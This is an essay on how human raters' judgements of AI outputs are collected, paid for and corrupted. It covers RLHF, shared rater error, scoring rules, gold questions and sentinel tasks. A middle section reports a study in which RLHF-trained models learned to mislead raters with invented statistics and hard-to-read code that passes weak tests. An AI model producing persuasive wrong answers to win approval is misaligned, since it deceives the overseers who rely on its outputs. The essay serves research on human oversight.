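# Eliciting truthful human judgements of AI outputs that raters find hard to evaluate

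## How human judgements of AI outputs are collected and used

Companies train and test AI systems built on large language models partly using human judgements of their outputs. Raters read what a system has written and record which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is. Companies usually train on these judgements with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits outputs that raters can judge quickly. But many outputs are now legal memos, long research reports or large bodies of code, and a rater may need an hour of work, or an education they lack, before their judgement is very informative.

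Paying raters to judge AI outputs creates two problems. Raters may skip the work because it takes time, and they may record something other than what they believe. Economists have studied both problems in the field of mechanism design, and some of their payment schemes are meant for judgements that nobody can check. Whether those schemes suit feedback on AI depends a good deal on how companies collect and use the feedback.

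### From one choice to a trained system

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a week while on lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and the developer draws two answers from its system. Answer A is fluent, well laid out and reassuring, and tells the user to go ahead. Answer B is short and clumsy but correct. It warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, and sends the user to a pharmacist. A rater sees the question with both answers side by side and picks one. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, usually without the rater's reasons.

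Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons for asking raters to compare answers. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The second reason is an empirical assumption that is safe for a short poem but much less safe for a question about drug interactions. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so a record of the rater's preference can be accurate even when both answers are wrong.

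The developer next trains a reward model, which is typically a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The chances depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over all the records.

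In the last stage, the AI system answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the system towards answers that score well. People read few of these outputs. Developers often then repeat the process, because comparisons are most useful when the outputs come from a recent version of the system. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. One popular variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the system directly on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, but uses the same formula.

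### Random error and shared error

Now let 100 raters compare the two answers about ibuprofen, and let 60 of them choose A, the polished and wrong one. The formula fits these records best when it gives A a 60% chance, which requires

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

So the wrong answer, A, gets the higher score. Hiring 10,000 more raters from the same pool does not help, because it only gives more precise estimates of the same 60% share and 0.41 gap in scores. A majority vote makes things worse. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking A, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

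Training can amplify the effect of a small reward gap between outputs A and B. A common training objective subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of producing A over B rise by a factor of exp(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41, multiplies those odds by about 58.

Developers usually train a reward model on one or a few judgements of each of a great many pairs of outputs, rather than on 100 judgements of one pair. The model learns whatever tendency runs through those judgements, such as a preference for tidy and confident answers.

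This is a shared error, meaning a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Random errors, such as misreading, clicking the wrong button or changing one's mind, have no common direction. Suppose every rater can see that B is right, but a fifth of them are tired and choose by coin toss. B still wins 90% of the comparisons, and its lead in score is about 2.2. The tired raters shrink the lead without reversing it, and collecting more judgements makes the estimate steadier.

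Random error in human judgements can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Mild preferences were unstable enough that the researchers tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer much better. The sample is small and the judgements were a matter of taste, but the result gives an idea of how reliable a single judgement is.

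However, this kind of consistency is not evidence against shared error. A rater who always picks the longer answer would score 100% on the repeat test. Length is easy to see, so raters can agree on it without judging quality. The same is true of confidence, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds formatting, flattery and the opening words of an answer to the list. A developer cannot diagnose the problem from the records alone, because a 60–40 split could mean that tastes differ, that most raters guessed, or that the same feature misled most raters, and all three produce the same value of 0.41.

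### Scales, rubrics and the missing "cannot assess" button

Many interfaces collect more than a simple choice between two answers. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. Developers commonly reduce the scale to chosen and rejected before training the reward model, which discards most of this detail. Some also collect ratings of single answers, say from 1 to 5, and keep them as side information. Consumer products often collect only a thumbs up or down. Lambert observes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that the number of points and the presence of a tie are design choices that change the data.

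Other designs break the judgement into parts. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) chose between two responses, then marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and wrote down their reasons. The platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) has raters score each response alone on criteria such as factual grounding and safety before they compare the responses side by side. It also shows them reference notes to give them a better basis than intuition. These notes make learning easier for raters, provided the notes are correct.

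A written rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, such as "mentions the risk to the kidneys". A rater who knows no pharmacology can apply that line correctly without being swayed by how polished the answer is, but whoever writes the rubric still has to know enough about the subject.

None of these formats lets raters report that they cannot follow either answer. A tie means that the two answers are about equally good, not that the rater was unable to judge them. A "cannot assess" option would record that inability, but Lambert's catalogue of interfaces, which covers ties, thumbs and written critiques, does not include one. The protocol in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) comes fairly close to offering this option. Its 16 raters had to read two research reports in full, choose one with no tie allowed,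 and state the main reason. They could also mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and low-confidence pairs were judged a second time. If the second rater comes from the same pool, this procedure reduces random error but not the errors that raters share.

The usefulness of a "cannot assess" button depends on how raters are paid when they choose it. If raters paid per item still get paid for skipping, the button is the most profitable response to a hard item, even one they could have worked out, but if skipping earns nothing, they have a reason to guess.

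### Who the raters are and what they earn

AI companies hire many of their raters through intermediaries. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, workers from data platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early batches thrown away. The buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions for raters, which outsiders seldom see.

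Much of the current recruiting is for specialists. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys. These rates are at the high end. The job board AITraining.jobs, by its own count in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), puts the median advertised rate on 5 December 2026 at $50 an hour, with a typical range of $35 to $150. Rates also vary widely within a single field. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median at $300 on one platform and $24 on another. All of these are advertised rates, and raters may take home less. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as a mix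 of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Specialists are more likely to be able to judge an output, but how they are paid can affect whether they do so. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who did annotation work for Invisible Technologies said that more tasks meant more money. A worker writing in The Spinoff in 2025 described being paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes on a task, then about $14 an hour for some minutes more, followed by a time-out. On many projects, this meant choosing between continuing at the lower rate, preparing unpaid and handing in poor work. According to Longreads' summary of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, earnings also depend on productivity metrics that workers find mysterious.

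Paying a flat fee per comparison discourages raters from checking. If a comparison pays $5, a rater who decides in five minutes earns $60 an hour, while one who spends another twenty minutes looking up a drug interaction earns $12 an hour. Paying only by the hour removes this penalty but still pays the same for a guess as for a researched answer. Employers screen for carelessness with attention checks or items whose answers they know, but these are better at catching raters who don't read the outputs than raters who read them but don't understand them.

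AI graders now make some of these judgements. Lambert says that people outside the companies don't know what mix of human and AI judgements is behind the latest models. In training on rubrics, a language model grades outputs against written criteria. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, counts this among the most popular topics in current AI research. Some AI graders favour whichever answer comes first, so the evaluation in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) showed its AI judges each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

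Even when an AI scores outputs, its scores often depend on human judgements. In one of the two methods in *PrivacyAlign*, an AI judge reads the human annotations on two reference responses and uses them to score new responses to the same prompt. A few human judgements then shape many AI scores, and any error the raters share would carry over into those scores.

### Paying for beliefs

A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns raters' reports into payments and a decision or estimate. Paying raters five dollars a click and feeding the clicks to a reward model is one example. Economists predict what raters will do under a mechanism by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no rater gains by changing only their own conduct. Flat pay per comparison has an equilibrium in which everyone clicks without reading. Unless raters care about the result for its own sake, careful checking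 by everyone is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could stop checking, save time and be paid the same.

The designer, meaning whoever sets the questions and payments, can do better by paying for accuracy, if the truth eventually comes out. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule: a payment for a prediction that is highest on average when the rater states their real belief. The quadratic rule is the best-known example. Let a rater state a probability p that answer A is correct, and let a panel of pharmacists settle the question afterwards. The rater receives

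$10 × (1 − (p − o)²),

where o is 1 if A turns out to be correct and 0 if it does not. For a rater who really believes there is a 70% chance that A is correct, the possible reports work out as follows.

| Stated probability | Pay if A is correct | Pay if A is wrong | Average at a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $7.50 |
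| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $7.00 |

Reporting a probability above or below their real belief lowers a rater's payment, on average, by $10 times the square of the difference. Many sensible-looking payment rules lack this property. If the payment were $10 × (1 − |p − o|), where p is the reported probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0), a rater who is 70% confident would average $5.80 for reporting honestly and $7.00 for claiming certainty.

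The quadratic rule secures a truthful report, meaning one that states what the rater believes, whether or not that belief is well informed. A designer usually wants an informed report, which is a truthful report made after the rater has learned their value. A rater's value is the judgement they would reach once they knew what bears on the output. Truthful and informed reports can differ widely. A rater who knows nothing about lisinopril can truthfully state 50% and collect $7.50 whatever the panel decides. The 60 raters who chose answer A may all have been sincere, in which case perfect honesty would not have changed the 0.41.

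The same rule gives raters some reason to find out the truth. A rater who starts at 50% and then learns the truth earns $10 instead of $7.50. At a wage of $30 an hour, the extra $2.50 covers five minutes of work. If the check takes 25 minutes, it costs the rater $12.50 in time, and the stake has to exceed $50 to make checking worthwhile. A rater who starts at 70% gains less from learning the truth, so the stake has to be about $60. To set the stake exactly, the designer would need to know the rater's starting belief and their cost of learning.

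Teachers have run into this with students who grade each other's work. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford course text on learning from human preferences, describes what Hartline and colleagues called the lazy peer grader. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every piece of work 80% could get an accuracy score of 96%. That student may be honest, since 80% may be a fair guess about an unread essay. Hartline and colleagues then looked for rules that widen the difference in reward between diligent and lazy graders. Like the quadratic rule, these rules need a reference to score the report against, such as a teacher's own grade, and many AI outputs have no such reference.

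## What raters miss when outputs are hard to judge

Suppose a rater picks answer A, the polished but wrong one about ibuprofen. They may have skimmed both answers and missed the warning in B, or read it without knowing enough pharmacology to tell whether it was right. They may not have been shown the fact that mattered, such as that the user already has weak kidneys. Or they may have understood everything and still preferred A, because they think a chatbot should reassure people and leave drug interactions to pharmacists.

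All four raters leave the same record, but payment can improve the judgements of only some of them.

| Why the judgement went wrong | What payment could change |
|---|---|
| The rater did not look closely | A good deal, if pay depends on what they find and they have time to look |
| The rater lacked the knowledge | Something: it can cover an hour of research or attract a specialist, but it cannot supply an education |
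| The rater could not see the relevant facts | Nothing, unless some effort would have uncovered them |
| The rater held different standards | Only what they report, since their standards stay the same |

A rater who skimmed the output, or lacked the knowledge to evaluate it, has not yet formed an informed judgement of it. Raters can also disagree when their judgements are all informed, because they have different standards.

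### Raters who do not look closely

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on the research platform Prolific to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. They were then shown the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

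This result weakens the case for a common safeguard, asking raters for written reasons. When participants missed a swap, the reasons they wrote were about as long as those they gave for responses they had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. The result is not quite a measure of careless judging, because the explanation page showed only one response, and a participant could have chosen carefully a minute earlier and then trusted the page.

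Wu also trained reward models on an existing set of preferences after randomly swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. Swapping 10% of them lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer would probably not notice. It mattered more which labels were wrong. With 30% of labels swapped, errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while the same number of errors on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Skimming therefore probably does the most damage on hard comparisons, which are also where raters are most tempted to skim.

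People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, have similar trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). These people are users, not paid raters, but a rater judging an agent's work faces the same volume of text.

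Payment is most likely to help with this kind of failure, because the rater already has the facts and a closer look takes only minutes. The payment has to depend on what the rater finds, so raising a flat fee would not help.

### Raters who try hard and still get it wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that paid raters for being right. The researchers took two small language models and trained them further with reinforcement learning. One, built on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote short programs. For the question-answering model, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests,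 a stand-in for the few simple tests that people tend to write when they check code.

People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could read the passage as they did so. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

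| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. Guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 58.5% means that the arguments were leading raters into a shared error. Some of the trained model's arguments relied on invented statistics or quotations. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

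Laziness does not explain these results. Raters earned $3 for a correct judgement on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could not have read a whole passage whatever bonus they were offered. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so ordinary readers could answer the questions given enough time. Much of the apparent lack of knowledge in this experiment may be due to the time limit, which a designer can extend.

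The bonus for judging programs had a separate flaw. With full confidence, a correct verdict paid $9 and a wrong one paid $1, while "unsure" paid $2. A student with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming certainty either way, so the students' stated confidence is weak evidence of what they believed. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a proper scoring rule and that they wanted to discourage "unsure" answers.

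In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. These models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The original study's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper does not mention the restriction.

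They then reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had ended at about 50%. They did not repeat the human study or test fixes to the other two versions.

The raters in the 2024 study did make mistakes, which are still good evidence that people under time pressure approve persuasive wrong answers. The study is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, although Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The study most clearly shows what a system learns from a judge who cannot see the relevant facts.

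### Facts that are not on the screen

The designer could often provide the missing facts, such as the source document, the user's earlier messages or the result of running the code. Providing them is a matter of interface design and privacy, and paying raters more does not make up for their absence. Other facts do not exist yet when the rater has to decide. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, reviewers chose between two candidates on 100 questions and answered again after learning the outcome. Of the 172 second answers that stated a clear preference, 170 matched the benchmark's label. Because the outcome nearly reveals the answer, this result is little evidence of the reviewers' skill, but it does show that people rarely disagree on such questions once they have the missing fact.

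In mental health, the outcome of a response may take years to appear, and a rater who reads a single exchange will usually never learn it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed psychiatrists who had rated AI responses to people in distress. One said that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. Another said that there is no objective test for a good response, and that the same response could suit one patient and harm another, so raters have to imagine who is reading it and may imagine different people.

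### Three psychiatrists, three standards

The ratings behind those interviews are some of the best evidence on how specialists judge AI outputs. The researchers wrote 90 messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and had four language models respond to each, producing 360 responses. Three certified psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, potential harm and how clearly the response conveyed an AI's limits. They did not know which model had written each response.

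The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Values under 0.40 are commonly considered poor, and those for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is still not good.

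Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement was principled and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Their best evidence comes from boundaries and disclaimers, the factor with the lowest agreement. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. In the interviews, C explained that to score high, a response had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. Random error doesn't produce a pattern like that, and more effort from either expert would not have changed it.

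The claim is less secure for the other factors. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so we don't know how often they would have changed their scores a week later. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can explain choices they never made, as Wu's participants did. The paper also presents Expert C's high scores for potential harm as part of a consistent outlook, saying C found the responses more dangerous and less helpful than the other raters did. But it describes 5 as the best score on every factor, which would mean C saw less danger than the others. With three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can show that principled disagreement happens but not how common it is.

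The raters also gave scores rather than comparing responses, and this version of the intraclass correlation counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. If A always scored one point above C, the two would still pick the same response in every pair, and the gap would not affect a reward model trained on their choices. Some of the disagreement was of this kind, since A's average score overall was 4.19 and C's was 3.64. The problem on boundaries is different, because a rater who gives 92% of responses the same score has almost no preferences for a reward model to learn.

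The researchers stress that the psychiatrists disagreed more on suicide than on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points respectively. That difference is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with the gaps between individual raters, which reached 1.69 points on boundaries.

Paying psychiatrists more would not settle whether an AI should always disclose that it is an AI. If the developer paid them to match each other's ratings, measured agreement might well rise, because psychiatrist C could start giving 4s. But the developer would then no longer know that C objects.

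### Why safety researchers disagree

Research proposals are hard to judge for several of these reasons at once, and Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to separate them in *TASTE*. They built a test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals, using the judgements of ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. The researchers read 135 proposals written by an AI model, three for each of 45 prompts, and scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each set of three. They first spent about six minutes alone on each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

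The first-round judgements were close to useless. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside their pair agreed 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only when researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, which they did in 65 of the 353 comparisons. Before discussion, agreement with strongly confident judgements was 59%.

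For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the expert label. Most pairs compared proposals from different prompts, and often no single outside researcher had scored both. To estimate human performance, they therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, and compared the two scores. Excluding ties, this comparison matched the label 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched it 60% of the time.

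So 77% describes agreement on pairs selected because someone found them easy to tell apart, and the label is one person's considered opinion. Suppose that each pair does have a right answer and that any two researchers err independently, each being right with probability q. They then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 53% corresponds to each researcher being right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to about 87%. But agreement would also be 77% if each were right only 13% of the time, so accuracy cannot be inferred from agreement alone. The calculation also doesn't hold if the researchers share errors.

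The recorded discussions give some idea of what went wrong. An AI model sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
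| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Paying for careful work might reduce the misreadings and some of the ignorance of earlier work, which together account for about a quarter of the disagreements. The different weights reflect different standards. The different expectations mostly concern experiments that nobody has run, so a rater could settle them only by doing the research. These shares also cover only disagreements, so they leave out cases where both researchers misread a proposal in the same way.

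All ten raters were specialists in AI safety, but they sometimes rated proposals outside their own part of the field. The paper recommends giving future raters topics closer to their own expertise. Mitchell and colleagues report a similar problem in programming, where experienced developers rely too heavily on AI when they work in an unfamiliar language. Hiring "a programmer" or "a safety researcher" as a rater therefore doesn't guarantee that the person knows the subject of a particular output.

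### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematical proofs ought to be easier to judge, because each is either correct or not and the whole argument is on the page. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some results came with proof code that lets a computer, rather than a rater, verify every step.

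Human readers have to check the results without such code. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned in its notes that some of these results may contain errors. OpenAI also estimated that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If a specialist needed two working days to check one manuscript, checking a hundred would take 200 working days, or most of a year, and few people would be qualified to check any given one.

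Payment could improve judgements of these manuscripts more than it could improve the psychiatrists' ratings. Mathematicians largely share a standard for what counts as a proof, and a reader who finds a gap can usually point to the line. Knowledge and time are scarce, but money can buy some of both. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). We can't tell from this how many errors remain, because nobody knows how many of the other manuscripts were read carefully in that time.

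Proof code also does not show whether a theorem is interesting or what it adds to earlier work. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Judging the importance of a correct theorem is closer to the task on which the safety researchers agreed 53% of the time.

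## Paying raters against answers that have been checked

A designer can pay raters for accuracy while knowing the right answers to only a few items, as long as raters cannot tell which ones. One way is to mix gold questions, which are items with known answers, into the ordinary work. Another is to spot-check the work afterwards by having someone reliable re-examine a random share of the finished judgements. Either way, a rater who wants a bonus for accuracy has a reason to take care over every item.

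Gold questions are easy to reuse. A pharmacist could settle the ibuprofen comparison once, and the designer could then show it to a thousand raters, though some may learn to recognise it or warn each other. Raters cannot predict which of their answers will be spot-checked, but each spot check takes additional expert time.

### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose the designer checks each item with probability q and pays a bonus B if the rater's judgement was right. A careful rater is right with probability a₁ and bears a cost c in time and effort. A careless rater is right with probability a₀ and bears no cost. On average the careful rater gains qBa₁ − c per item and the careless one gains qBa₀, so care pays when

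q × B × (a₁ − a₀) ≥ c.

The chance of a check, times the bonus, times the gain in accuracy must be at least the cost of the effort. Suppose careful work costs $3 (six minutes at $30 an hour) and raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. If the designer checks 10% of items, the bonus must be at least $3 / (0.1 × 0.3) = $100.

At that bonus, a careful rater collects an average of $9 per item and a careless one collects $6. The designer spends $9 to get $3 worth of effort, because a rater who guesses still wins most of the bonuses. The designer can recover some of this money by lowering the fixed fee, but only until the fee reaches zero.

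The average payout stays the same when checks are more frequent. If half of the items are checked, the bonus can fall to $20, but careful raters still earn an average of $9 per item, and the designer needs five times as much of the expert's time. By this arithmetic, the cheapest plan is to check one item in a thousand and pay $10,000 for it. But real raters dislike such gambles, and they may not believe that the company will pay.

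As with the quadratic rule, the designer has to know what effort costs and how much it helps. If another item needs half an hour of research, worth $15 of the rater's time, the $100 bonus is too small and the rater is better off guessing. A single bonus for all items therefore tends to fail on the hardest ones. This mechanism is not detail-free, which is economists' term for a mechanism that works without the designer knowing raters' beliefs or their costs of learning.

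### When the AI is usually right

When a rater's job is to approve or correct the answers of an AI that is right 99% of the time, a rater who approves everything without reading it is 99% accurate. Perfect checking raises that accuracy by one percentage point. To offset the same $3 of effort at the same 10% check rate, the bonus has to be $3 / (0.1 × 0.01) = $3,000.

| AI accuracy | Gain from perfect checking | Bonus needed | Average bonus paid per item |
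|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | $300 | $30 |
| 99% | 1 point | $3,000 | $300 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | $30,000 | $3,000 |

At 99% accuracy, finding one error takes 100 checks, or $300 of effort, and costs the designer $30,000 in bonuses. In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon called this problem the human–AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational manager may delay adopting a better AI, use it without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

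Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They prove that when pay is proportional to accuracy and raters are indifferent to risk, the average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They find that under any other rule that rewards only accuracy, the payment also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but their lower bound can rise much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. The theorem covers both gold questions and random spot checks.

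The proof of the general result requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A designer who knows the error rate can pay much less per answer by offering one bonus for a large batch. Suppose a rater judges 1,000 answers from the 99% accurate AI, and the designer checks 100 at random and pays the bonus only if the rater judged all 100 correctly. A rater who approves everything passes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, while a perfect checker always passes. Checking all 1,000 answers costs the rater $3,000, so a bonus of about $4,730 is enough. That is less than $5 per answer instead of $300. But a rater could lose the bonus for 100 hours of work because of a single mistake.

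Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. On a small share of items, called sentinel tasks, the designer shows the rater a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus if the rater corrects it. If 5% of items are sentinels and careful checking always catches the planted error, a $60 bonus covers the $3 of effort, since 0.05 × $60 = $3. A rater who approves everything earns no bonus. The average cost is $3 per item however accurate the AI is on the other 95%, because the reward for checking no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. Ordinary gold questions lack this advantage if the AI is also right on 99% of them.

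The designer can make a sentinel by altering a good answer or by reusing a real mistake that someone has already corrected. Real mistakes are harder for raters to recognise as sentinels. A rater's incentive to check an item depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel, so partial recognition weakens the incentive without destroying it. If raters can pick out every sentinel at a glance, they have no reason to check anything else.

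The model also assumes that a rater either finds an error or accepts the AI's answer. In a yes-or-no task, however, a rater could reject every answer without reading it and collect every sentinel bonus. To prevent this, a designer would have to deduct money for false alarms or make raters point to the error.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated raters, who chose their effort by the model's own formula. On data from a survey after the 2020 US election, the scheme matched the precision of the rival methods for about 80% less money. It still outperformed them when the simulated raters responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designer expected. Real raters may differ in other ways. For example, the model assumes that they know the AI's error rate, whereas *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability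 change where they put their effort.

Bastani and Cachon also suggest directing people to the tasks where the AI is likely to fail. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried something similar at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They built an AI fact-checker, which was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Paid human raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. A rater who copied the AI would therefore have been more accurate than one who did the research, so no accuracy bonus could have made independent research pay better than copying.

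On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, human majorities were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences alone raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. If a single rater could achieve the same gain of about 11 points over the AI on these sentences for $3 of effort, the bonus at a 10% check rate would still be high, at roughly $280.

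Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar policy from another fact-checking experiment, in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in their analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and leaves the rest to people. But nobody then looks for the AI's confident mistakes, which may be the ones a safety team most wants to find.

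### Golden questions for preference data

Approving a factual claim is simpler than choosing between two chatbot answers, where careful raters can disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to such comparisons. Its model gives each rater a level of commitment, θ, between 0 and 1, which the company cannot observe. In one version, the rater judges properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. In another, θ multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a gap of 2 there, a fully committed rater picks the better answer 88% of the time, a half-committed one 73%, and one with no commitment 50%.

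The company estimates θ from a rater's answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold. A longer test is more precise, which lets raters ease off until they are only just above the threshold, where they still sometimes fail. As n grows, the chance of wrongly failing them therefore falls more slowly than the exponential rate it would follow if their effort stayed fixed at a level above the threshold.

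Because of this, Liu and colleagues prove, the company's loss compared with an ideal world in which it controls effort directly shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n).

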